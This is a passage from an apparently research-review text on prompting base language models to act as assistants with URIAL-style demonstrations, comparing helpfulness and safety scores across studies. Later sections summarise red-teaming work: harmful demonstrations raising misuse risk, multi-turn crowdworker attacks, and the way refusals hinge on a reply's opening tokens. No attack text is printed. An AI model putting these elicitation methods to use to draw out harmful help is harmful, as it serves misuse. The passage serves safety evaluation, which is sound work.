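Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models and on a different benchmark, MT-Bench. It has 80 demanding questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of just-eval-instruct came from MT-Bench. In all nine pairs they compared, five of which appear here, the tuned model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL.

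| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

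URIAL beat the tuned models on the first turn only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the three base models that Lin and colleagues had used. The original result therefore holds for those two models but not for the others. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned models' score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best demonstrations may differ between base models, and that URIAL's were chosen without the newer models in mind.

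The gap between the prompted and tuned models varied by category, though each category has only ten questions. Llama 3 8B with URIAL came fairly close to its tuned version in the humanities, at 8.90 against 9.90, but scored 2.60 against 5.05 in mathematics and 5.25 against 9.16 in extracting information from a text. This fits the view that a prompt supplies style more easily than skill. GPT-4's base model showed almost the opposite pattern, coming close to the tuned model in mathematics, at 5.98 against 6.80, but falling far behind in the humanities, at 5.93 against 9.95. These scores average both turns, so trouble with follow-up questions may account for some of the difference.

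Follow-up questions were the main weakness. GPT-4's base model trailed the tuned model by 1.00 points on the first turn and by 3.99 on the second. URIAL's demonstrations each contain one question and one answer, so they don't show that a later question may depend on an earlier answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three demonstrations to two turns each, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, with a line separating them from the single-turn ones, raised it to 6.71. The tuned model still scored higher, at 7.73. With Mistral 7B v0.2, extending the demonstrations raised the score only from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as that model's score without a URIAL prompt.

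### How much is due to the prompt?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the method by running Mistral 7B v0.2 with every combination of the three demonstrations, with and without the written rules. The rules made no clear difference to scores on either turn, but first-turn scores rose with the number of demonstrations.

That finding applies to ordinary questions, since MT-Bench doesn't test whether a model declines harmful requests. The URIAL prompt that Zhao and colleagues print also differs from the one described above. Its rules concern only the quality of answers and the range of tasks, and its demonstrations are about renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and frying a turkey. A rule against harmful content or a demonstration of a refusal might still matter for harmful requests. When a study reports results "with URIAL", it is worth checking which version it used.

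Decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, mattered a great deal. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The URIAL code used temperature 0 and a penalty of 1.15. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 was already a tolerable assistant without demonstrations, scoring 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

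The base model's score varied a lot with the decoding settings, and temperature seemed to have the most influence. This makes sense given how base models fail. If a good answer is the most likely continuation but far from the only likely one, random sampling will often miss it. A model that tends to repeat the question will do so less under a repetition penalty. With URIAL, the base model's score was stable under almost all settings, and the tuned model's score was stable under all of them.

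Still, decoding can't explain all of URIAL's benefit. Lin and colleagues used the same decoding settings for every base model they tested, including those given only a template, and URIAL raised Llama 2 7B's helpfulness score from 3.05 to 4.22. A second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Mistral 7B v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons with no examples and 8.2% with URIAL. The small gap between 6.61 and 7.00 may partly reflect an insensitive test.

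A careful comparison of compliance with harmful requests would also have to hold the decoding settings fixed. If one study samples at temperature 1 and another always takes the most likely token, a difference in compliance may have nothing to do with their demonstrations.

### Must the answers match the questions?

Earlier research had found that demonstrations can work even when their answers are wrong. In classification tasks, where the model picks a label for each text, giving the examples random labels reduced performance only slightly. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test for open-ended questions by changing the three URIAL demonstrations in several ways. The table gives first-turn MT-Bench scores.

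| What the prompt showed | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The same answers, each moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

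Using the answers alone gave nearly all of the benefit. The model therefore mostly picks up what a good answer looks like, as Lin and colleagues had supposed when they restyled the demonstrations. Using the questions alone hurt performance, probably because it led the model to write more questions.

The wrong pairings show that style is not all that matters. When each answer was moved to another question, the prompt kept all the same words, but Mistral's score fell by almost two points, to below its score with no demonstrations. Random answers from the same category, such as a solution to a different coding problem, did less damage because they still had a suitable form. Answers from other categories were wrong in both form and content and gave the worst scores. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, replies that ignore the questions are evidence that the prompt is a kind of text where replies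 do that, and the model continues it accordingly. With six demonstrations instead of three, the moved answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 2.13, where the minimum is 1.

So a demonstration shows at least two things about an answer, its form and how it relates to the request. For an ordinary question, that relation is relevance. For a harmful request, it also includes whether the assistant helps or declines, and a model this sensitive to mismatched answers could plausibly learn which to do from a few examples too.

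In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues fed 25 existing answers to Mistral 7B v0.2, with and without URIAL, and compared its probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed substantially for only the first few tokens and were almost the same after that. By contrast, tuning on as few as three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer. URIAL therefore seems to work mainly by changing how an answer begins, after which the model continues from what it has already written. This matches the token comparison by Lin and colleagues and the finding that the first few tokens of a reply can greatly change how often the Olmo 3 base model refuses.

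The URIAL prompt does not improve tuned models. Adding it to the tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.2 lowered the model's first-turn score from 7.92 to 7.58.

### Newer base models

The pretraining data of newer base models may include other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also warns of this for Llama and Mistral. Such a base model would match a tuned model on more tokens and need less prompting to act as an assistant.

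Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem by mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. For Olmo 3, that is before the midtraining stage in which its developers add instruction data. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and SmolLM3 3B, a small model from Hugging Face, and they also gave the superficial alignment hypothesis a precise form. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

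C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits, including any prompt, training data or new weights it contains. C is thus the least information one must add to the model to reach the target. The hypothesis is then that C is small for many hard tasks once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit.

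Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Ordinary few-shot prompts and URIAL-style prompts, which explain the task and give two examples, did best at the smallest program sizes, where the gains were mostly modest. Tuning on a small set of examples did better at larger sizes, and the longest programs, which stored new weights, did best overall.

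This definition addresses some of the criticism. Raghavendra and colleagues are right that scores keep rising with more examples, but a task can take little information to do well and much more to do very well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the method of Chen and colleagues, because retraining only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B took a lot of information and still gave poor accuracy. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a last layer can extract it. That seems fair for mathematics, but it doesn't undermine the result for harmful requests, where the last layer was enough.

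On instruction following, the Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score, whereas URIAL's 671 words take up roughly 4 kilobytes before compression. The test checks exact requirements, such as writing only in lowercase, which a demonstration of a friendly, well-organised answer does little to teach. For the tuned models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further improvement. This may be partly because their training had included data for this test.

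## How many demonstrations are needed, and does it matter what they show?

URIAL uses three demonstrations, Han's method retrieved about nine for each request, and Askell and colleagues wrote 14. A base model may need different numbers of demonstrations to answer at all, to answer well, and to answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The effect of the number is also hard to separate from the effect of the content, because researchers who add demonstrations usually also change what the demonstrations show.

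### Enough to answer, and enough to answer well

Base models can give tolerable answers without any demonstrations, as Mistral 7B v0.2 did in the MT-Bench results above with a template and suitable decoding settings. Good answers require a little more, though one demonstration may be enough for a large model. Lin and colleagues tried a version of URIAL with the rules and only the demonstration about renewable energy, which cut the prompt from 1,011 tokens to 543. The Llama 2 70B base model then scored 4.60 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.70 with a template alone and 4.72 with all three demonstrations. The rules and one demonstration together therefore produced almost nine tenths of the full prompt's gain.

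Going from three demonstrations to eight doubled the prompt to about 2,000 tokens and slightly lowered helpfulness, from 4.22 to 4.08 for Llama 2 7B and from 4.57 to 4.52 for Mistral 7B. Answers also became 20 to 25 words shorter on average. The five extra demonstrations covered mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. Some of these topics may call for shorter answers than a list of energy sources does, and the models may have copied the shorter length. If so, helpfulness fell because of what the new demonstrations showed rather than how many there were.

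Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured the effect of content with the number held at one. They had a base model answer 50 requests, first without a demonstration and then with one, and graded both sets of answers. For a quality v, such as helpfulness, they defined the value impact of a demonstration c as the average change in the grade over the set of requests Q:

δ(c) = (1/|Q|) Σ [ v(P(q, c)) − v(P(q)) ]

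Here P(q) is the model's answer to the request q alone, P(q, c) is its answer with the demonstration in the prompt, and the sum runs over all requests in Q.

Twenty ordinary demonstrations, picked from a larger pool for their high value impact and used one per prompt, raised helpfulness by an average of 0.26 points in their original wording. GPT-4o then rewrote their answers to be longer and friendlier, with an introduction, numbered steps and a summary. The rewritten versions raised helpfulness by 1.69 points, a very large difference for a single demonstration. GPT-4o also did the grading, so part of the gain may come from its scoring its own style higher.

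### Do more demonstrations keep helping?

Zhao and colleagues found that first-turn MT-Bench scores rose as the number of demonstrations increased from zero to three. They also tested many more demonstrations on Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing five random samples of each size from SkillMix, a high-quality set of 4,000 questions and answers written to combine several skills. They ran these tests both with and without URIAL's demonstrations in front.

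First-turn scores rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 3 to 10 and 20, then levelled off, with no clear benefit beyond 30. Mistral's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, had room for about 50 demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200, but its score fell slightly after 100. Scores on follow-up questions fell as the number of demonstrations grew, eventually below those of the base model without demonstrations, probably again because all the added demonstrations had only one turn.

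Prompting seems to get most of its benefit from the first few examples, while tuning on the same examples continues to benefit from more. With Llama 3.1 8B, putting 3 to 30 examples in the prompt worked better than tuning on them, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best first-turn score from prompting. With Mistral, the two methods performed equally well up to about 50 examples, after which tuning kept improving.

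Zhao and colleagues also looked for the best demonstrations to add to URIAL. They tried 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration, kept one that gave a high MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. They then tested the resulting prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is scored by win rate.

| Demonstrations | Mistral 7B v0.2, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B v0.2, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval |
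|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| Plus one chosen | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Plus two chosen | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Plus three chosen | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

Adding one chosen demonstration was enough to match the best first-turn score that either model had reached with random demonstrations. The next two added only 0.20 points in total on Llama 3.1 8B and nothing on Mistral. The MT-Bench gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team used that benchmark to choose the demonstrations. On AlpacaEval, the first added demonstration helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse.

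The source of the demonstrations mattered even with only three. Three random SkillMix examples did as well as URIAL's on Mistral and better on Llama 3.1 8B. Three from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality collection, did worse than URIAL's on both models. The best content may also depend on the model. Huang and colleagues replaced the answers in URIAL's three demonstrations with GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The 7B and 13B Llama 2 models did better with the original answers, while the 70B model nearly always did better with GPT-4's.

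Lin and colleagues found three demonstrations slightly more helpful than eight, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw gains up to 20 or 30. The two studies used different demonstrations, models and tests, so there is little reason to expect a single best number. For ordinary questions, a few good demonstrations seem to bring most of the benefit, and adding more than a few dozen seems to bring no further gain.

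### URIAL's safety scores

The figures so far measure helpfulness. Lin and colleagues also tested safety on 200 harmful requests. ChatGPT graded each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 being the safest.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| Plain demonstrations | 1.97 | – | – |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 2.17 | – | – |
| URIAL, one demonstration | – | – | 4.88 |
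| URIAL, three demonstrations | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |

Plain and retrieved demonstrations barely improved safety, even though the retrieved ones brought Llama 2 7B's helpfulness to 3.98, close to URIAL's 4.22. A base model can therefore have enough demonstrations to answer ordinary questions well and still reply unsafely to harmful ones.

For Llama 2 7B, going from three demonstrations to eight raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97. The original three already included a refusal demonstration, and one of the five additions was a safety example. The total number of demonstrations and the number of safety examples rose together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would add five demonstrations on harmless topics only, or replace one of the original harmless demonstrations with the safety example.

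The 0.68-point gap is also similar in size to the differences between studies. With three demonstrations and the same base model, URIAL scored 4.42 for safety in tests by Hua and colleagues and 4.97 in tests by Huang and colleagues. Both teams used GPT-4o as the grader but selected different subsets of the requests. A gap within one study is better evidence than a gap of the same size between studies, but this one isn't a precise estimate of the effect of five more demonstrations.

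The 70B result is more informative. With only the rules and the demonstration about renewable energy, the model scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 with a template. That demonstration contains nothing to decline, so it can't have shown the model how to refuse. The rules, which forbid harmful content, are the more likely cause of the higher score.

### Can written rules replace demonstrations?

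Huang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the URIAL prompt while always keeping the template. The table gives their safety scores for the Llama 2 base models on 100 harmful requests.

| Added to the template | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Rules | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Three demonstrations | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| Rules and three demonstrations | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

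For the 70B model, the rules alone produced most of the improvement, which supports this reading of Lin and colleagues' result. The rules helped the smaller models less. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the 7B model scored only 2.24 with URIAL's rules and no demonstrations. Larger models may be better at applying a written instruction to a new request, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

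At every model size, the three demonstrations without rules did better than the rules without demonstrations. One of the three shows a refusal, so this doesn't mean that any three demonstrations would have worked. The 70B model could evidently pick up the intended behaviour from either the rules or the demonstrations, so including both added little.

Adding rules to the template and demonstrations made the smaller models slightly less helpful. The 7B model's safety score rose from 4.75 to 4.97, but its helpfulness fell from 4.29 to 4.05. The 13B model's helpfulness fell much less, and the 70B model became slightly more helpful. Zhao and colleagues saw no loss of helpfulness with Mistral, but their prompt had different rules.

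A low safety score is not the same as a high compliance rate. When the 70B model got the rules without the template or any demonstrations, its safety score was 1.55, but its output averaged only eight words. Replies that short can hardly have contained much harmful help. These tables don't show how many requests each model helped with.

### One refusal demonstration among three

Hua and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of what demonstrations show from the effect of how many there are. All their prompts had three demonstrations. In one set, all three showed answers to ordinary questions. In another, two showed such answers and the third showed a refusal of a harmful request, with an explanation and constructive guidance. GPT-4o graded the replies from three base models.

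| Base model | Safety: three ordinary | Safety: two ordinary, one refusal | Helpfulness: three ordinary | Helpfulness: two ordinary, one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.81 | 4.45 | 4.09 | 3.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.13 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.58 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.79 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 3.44 |

Including a refusal demonstration raised safety in every model, and by much more than it lowered helpfulness. For Llama 2 7B, safety rose by 1.64 points, more than twice the gain from increasing the number of URIAL demonstrations from three to eight. The extra safety example is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the URIAL gain. The comparison is imperfect because the team searched for the best combination with a refusal and the best without one, so the ordinary demonstrations may also have differed.

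The size of the effect varied by model. Mistral scored 4.13 even without a refusal demonstration, so ordinary demonstrations were nearly enough for it on this scale. OLMo scored only 2.69 with a refusal demonstration. The team had to cut some of the prompt to fit OLMo's short context window, which may explain part of the low score, but URIAL did no better on OLMo (2.70).

Value impact shows how much a single demonstration can change the safety score. A demonstration about making coffee with a French press raised the score by 0.01 points, and a formal letter to a landlord lowered it by 0.13. A demonstration about opting out of a website's cookies raised it by 0.59. The request was harmless, but the answer began by saying that the assistant couldn't look up that site, then gave general advice about browsers. The model may have picked up some tendency to decline from this answer, even though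 the reason for declining was innocent. The best safety demonstration, which turned down a harmful request and pointed the user to better help, raised the score by 1.95.

Style mattered for refusals too. Across 20 safety demonstrations, the average gain was 1.93 points with the original wording and 2.19 after GPT-4o rewrote them as a refusal followed by useful guidance. When GPT-4o instead used the styles that worked well for ordinary questions, the gain fell to between 0.04 and 0.31. The topic hadn't changed, so the harmful request evidently wasn't what made the model safer. Perhaps the friendlier versions made the refusal less clear.

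Some of the team's results don't fit this account. A safety demonstration in the friendly style did little by itself, yet a set of three that included one brought Llama 2 7B to 4.17. Simply combining the two best ordinary demonstrations with the best safety demonstration, apparently in their original wording, reached only 2.55. Demonstrations can affect one another, so adding up their separate effects doesn't predict the effect of the whole prompt.

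Choosing the demonstrations carefully seems to have mattered less for safety than for helpfulness. When the team replaced the 20 high-scoring candidates of each kind with random ones and repeated the rest of the procedure, the best set with a refusal demonstration improved safety by 2.23 points instead of 2.24, while the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.90 to 1.78. One clear refusal may work about as well as another, at least on tests where most requests are plainly harmful.

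### Fourteen polite conversations under pressure

An earlier experiment suggests that many demonstrations can fail where the content doesn't fit the problem. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Some models were base models with one plain example of a conversation in the prompt. Others used the 14 conversations by Askell and colleagues, none of which shows a refusal of a dangerous request. (The team could also train a model to imitate the effect of this prompt, so that it didn't take up space in the context window. Earlier work had found little difference between the two.)

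Models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters were not significantly harder to attack when prompted with the 14 conversations than with the single example. The 14-conversation prompt had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed requests.

A likely reason is that the tests differed. A crowdworker could react to each reply and try again, usually over one to four turns. At every turn, the worker also saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so the model had two chances to fail. Lin and colleagues later took half of their 200 safety requests from these attacks, but kept them fixed. A prompt that scores well on fixed requests may do much worse against people who adapt, as the prompted version of Gopher did when Perez and colleagues trained a question writer against it.

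The result is evidence against the idea that length alone makes a prompt full of good behaviour safe. It doesn't show that demonstrations are useless against adaptive attacks, because Ganguli and colleagues didn't test a version of the prompt with refusal demonstrations, and their models were older than those in the other studies.

### Harmful demonstrations

The studies above used demonstrations to make base models more helpful or safer. Wang and colleagues used harmful demonstrations to measure the misuse potential of the 7B and 13B Llama 2 base models. The models' risk scores levelled off at about three demonstrations. When the researchers kept the total fixed and increased the share of harmful demonstrations, the scores rose.

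The agreement with URIAL's three demonstrations is suggestive, but the two counts measure different things. The risk score averages several grades, which cover both whether a reply does what the request asks and how good the reply is. A plateau in the average could therefore mean that three demonstrations were enough for the model to answer, to answer well, or to answer what it would otherwise have refused. The last is the hardest to establish with these models because, as Wang and colleagues note, base models rarely reject requests, which leaves few refusals to overcome.

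In three comparisons on each model, using richer rather than plainer demonstrations noticeably changed the quality of the answers but moved relevance, the grade closest to compliance, by at most 0.05 points out of 5. So the features that improved an answer had almost no effect on whether the model went along with the request. Similarly, on ordinary questions, a model needed little help to answer, but good examples helped it answer well.

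With a fixed total, each extra harmful demonstration replaces a harmless one, so the rise seen with a larger harmful share could come from more harmful demonstrations, fewer harmless ones, or both. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the two numbers separately, with totals of 4 to 128 in their main comparison, and found that the effect of the harmless ones differed between models. But all the models they tested were tuned. The same pattern may not hold for base models, which lack a safety-tuned model's training to treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

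### Do the counts apply to newer base models?

Apart from Anthropic's early models, the counts for base models in this section come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Llama 3.1 8B is among the newest. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) plotted how its base and tuned versions responded to increasing numbers of demonstrations. The tuned version started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but the probability eventually levelled off for both. The paper measured the probability of given answers, not the share of requests that received help, so its curves can't be converted directly into a number of demonstrations needed for compliance.

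Newer base models may need fewer or more demonstrations. Developers now include instructions and answers in some pretraining data, which should reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs to answer at all, perhaps to zero. The number needed to change a refusal could be larger, since the Qwen3.5 9B base model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests in the test by Peng and colleagues. But that number could also be small if the refusals depend mainly on the opening words of the reply. Three demonstrations is a reasonable starting point for testing such a model, but finding the point where more demonstrations stop having much effect would require testing several numbers with the same mixture of content.

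## How does a prompted base model compare with tuned models on harmful requests?

Wang and colleagues report that a base model given harmful demonstrations can be as risky as a chat model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. However, their risk score combines whether a model complies with how good its answer is. The separate grades suggest that the base models already complied with many harmful requests without demonstrations, and that the demonstrations mostly improved the answers.

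### The 2024 comparison

The team tested five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two 7B models from Chinese developers, Baichuan2 and InternLM. They collected 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibits, such as fraud and malware. Each base model answered the requests with a template alone, with URIAL, with three "plain" demonstrations, and with three harmful demonstrations that the team wrote for the study.

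For comparison, the team fine-tuned each model's chat version on a small amount of harmful data so that it would comply with harmful requests. They didn't report results for the chat versions without this fine-tuning, so the experiment can only show whether prompting a base model works about as well as undoing a chat model's safety tuning. The gap between a prompted base model and an ordinary safety-tuned one is probably wide, since Llama 2 chat models gave no harmful answers to direct requests in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

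GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5 on five aspects. Relevance is how well the reply follows the request, from 1 for a refusal or an off-topic reply to 5 for a reply that directly achieves the user's aim. Clarity is conciseness and structure, factuality is accuracy, depth is how well the reply supports its points, and detail is technical detail. The table gives the risk score, which is the average of the five grades, with relevance in brackets.

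| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Plain demonstrations | Harmful demonstrations | Chat version, fine-tuned to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 (3.93) | 3.61 (2.52) | 3.75 (4.57) | 4.30 (4.44) | 3.93 (3.92) |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 (3.70) | 3.29 (1.32) | 3.54 (4.75) | 4.15 (4.25) | 3.75 (3.28) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 (3.55) | 3.29 (1.22) | 3.71 (4.72) | 4.20 (4.22) | 3.70 (3.14) |
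| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 (3.05) | 3.29 (2.57) | 3.28 (4.51) | 3.80 (4.41) | 3.54 (4.34) |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 (3.25) | 3.59 (3.02) | 3.42 (4.34) | 3.99 (4.30) | 2.96 (3.74) |

The harmful demonstrations gave the highest average for every model, which is the basis of the paper's main claim. The conditions rank in a different order when compared by the figures in brackets.

### Adding up the grades

With URIAL, the Llama 2 70B model had a relevance of 1.22, close to the minimum, so it must have refused or misunderstood nearly every request. With the template alone, it went along with requests far more often, yet its risk score was lower.

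| Llama 2 70B | Template only | URIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.55 | 1.22 |
| Clarity | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| Factuality | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Depth | 2.21 | 3.77 |
| Detail | 2.02 | 1.49 |
| Sum | 15.65 | 16.46 |
| Average (sum ÷ 5) | 3.13 | 3.29 |

URIAL lost 2.33 points on relevance and 0.53 on detail, but gained 3.67 on the other three aspects. A refusal can be perfectly clear and contain nothing false, and it also earns points for depth if it gives reasons. An ideal refusal, with 1 for relevance and detail and 5 for everything else, would average 3.4, more than any of the five base models scored with the template alone. For all five, URIAL raised the risk score and lowered relevance.

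Scores of about 4 are easier to interpret, because refusals alone can't produce them. With harmful demonstrations, Llama 2 7B averaged above 3.9 in each of the eight categories, which suggests that the effect is general. The team also tested the two smaller Llama 2 models in English, Chinese, German and French, and took averages above 3 as a sign that the effect carries over between languages. Those averages are much weaker evidence, because a model that refused everything could also average above 3.

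Compared with the template alone, the harmful demonstrations raised Llama 2 7B's five grades by a total of 6.24 points. Relevance rose by 0.51 points, about 8% of the total, while depth rose by 1.92. Across the five models, relevance accounted for 8% to 17% of the gain. It had less room to rise because the 7B model already scored 3.93 on relevance without demonstrations.

The demonstrations raise compliance slightly, but most of the increase in "risk" comes from better answers to requests the model already tended to attempt. This still matters for misuse, because a good answer is more useful than a vague one to someone with a harmful aim, but it is different from demonstrations overcoming a tendency to refuse.

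### Were the plain demonstrations harmless?

To isolate the effect of harmful content, one would compare harmful demonstrations with harmless ones of similar length and style. The plain demonstrations were almost certainly harmful too, so they probably can't serve as that control. Wang and colleagues took them from their own dataset, which they describe as a collection of malicious prompts. The answers were written by text-davinci-001, an early tuned model from OpenAI.

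The relevance grades fit this reading. For every model, the plain demonstrations led to higher relevance than the ones written for the study, by 0.04 to 0.50 points. If both sets were harmful, either would have been enough to make the models comply, and the plain set then produced fuller answers. It would be hard to explain why a harmless plain set led to more compliance than harmful demonstrations did.

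The main comparison has no condition where the prompt contains only ordinary questions and answers. URIAL doesn't provide one, because it includes a refusal and rules against harmful content. The team's other experiment, which kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and raised the harmful share, comes closer. But it's quite possible that harmless demonstrations would have produced much of the same compliance by getting the model to answer. In tests by Hua and colleagues, Llama 2 7B had only a middling safety score with three ordinary demonstrations.

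### What human attackers found

That study used fixed requests, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack the models in conversation, 38,961 times in all. The researchers found that a base model with 14 polite conversations in its prompt was no harder to provoke than one with a single example. The experiment had no condition without demonstrations, because a bare base model would not have taken part in a conversation. If one three-turn example already gets the model to act as an assistant, the longer prompt may have added little.

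Two other kinds of model in the study used a scoring model, which the team trained on attackers' choices to rate how harmless a reply is. In rejection sampling, the model with the 14-conversation prompt wrote 16 replies, and the attacker saw only the two rated most harmless. The team made the tuned models by training the prompted model with reinforcement learning to write replies that would score well.

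Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every size, even though it only selected from the prompted model's replies. The prompted model could evidently produce a harmless reply at least once in 16 tries, but not reliably on each try. Many of the selected replies were evasive, though, so some of this safety came from not answering.

The paper's best-known result is that only the models trained with reinforcement learning became more resistant to attack as they got larger. This result is based on a scoring model that rated each conversation by its most harmful reply. By that measure, the 52B reinforcement learning model did as well as rejection sampling. But the attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

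The team acknowledges that the two measures may differ because the tuned models were trained to score well with the scoring model. Each tuned model was also trained with a scoring model of its own size, so the larger ones may have had a better scoring model. The safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning improved the larger models by the standard they were trained on. The attackers' ratings are an imperfect check, however. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, the agreement between them and the original attackers was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

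### Why URIAL can still score well

URIAL's high safety scores are consistent with these results. On the 240 fixed requests, its relevance grades of 1.32 and 1.22 for the two larger Llama 2 models agree with Lin and colleagues' scores. The effect was weaker in the 7B models. InternLM's relevance fell only from 3.25 to 3.02, so the protection depended heavily on the model even on fixed single-turn requests.

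Models look worse against human attackers than on fixed requests partly because the test with attackers counts the worst of several replies. Suppose a prompted model gives a harmful reply to 5% of requests, a good result on a fixed test. In a four-turn conversation with two replies per turn, an attacker sees eight replies. If each has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, even though the model is the same.

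A conversation lets attackers adapt, and it also keeps the model's earlier replies in the prompt. If one of those replies partly helps with a harmful request, it may act as another demonstration, this time of an assistant that helps, and weaken the effect of the original prompt. This is plausible given how demonstrations work, but Ganguli and colleagues didn't test it.

URIAL might have done better against the crowdworkers than the 14 conversations did, because it includes a refusal demonstration. But its demonstrations are single-turn, which already causes trouble with ordinary follow-up questions, so it might not have done as well against the crowdworkers as it did on fixed requests.

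### Measuring compliance and quality separately

The scoring problem has a fairly simple solution, which is to multiply compliance and quality instead of averaging them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, define the expected harm of a model as

EH = (1 − RR) × H_cond

Here RR is the share of harmful requests that get no compliant answer, and H_cond is the average severity of the compliant answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A refusal now contributes zero, even if it is clear and truthful.

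Suppose one model complies with 2% of harmful requests, with an average severity of 80, and another complies with 60%, with an average severity of 30. Multiplying compliance rate by severity gives an expected harm of 1.6 for the first model and 18 for the second, although the first would look more dangerous on severity alone. Jin and colleagues therefore report the two factors as a pair. In their tests of 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, the models that resisted attacks best didn't give less usable answers when they did comply. The product of the two factors is only a rough summary, since it assumes an answer scored 80 is twice as bad as one scored 40.

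Grading base models' replies requires one more category. FUSE sorts replies into refusals, empty replies and compliant ones, so a page of invented questions would count as compliant and then presumably get a very low severity score. The product of compliance rate and severity might be about right, but the compliance rate would be much too high. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses a separate label for degenerate repetition that neither helps nor refuses. Its graders look for usable harmful help first, so a harmful answer that opens with an apology doesn't count as a refusal.

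The industry group MLCommons also no longer judges replies only by whether they refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses one score for whether a reply makes the harmful aim seem legitimate and another for whether it gives practical help. A reply that condemns an act and then explains how to do it scores low on the first and high on the second.

### Graders that misjudge base models

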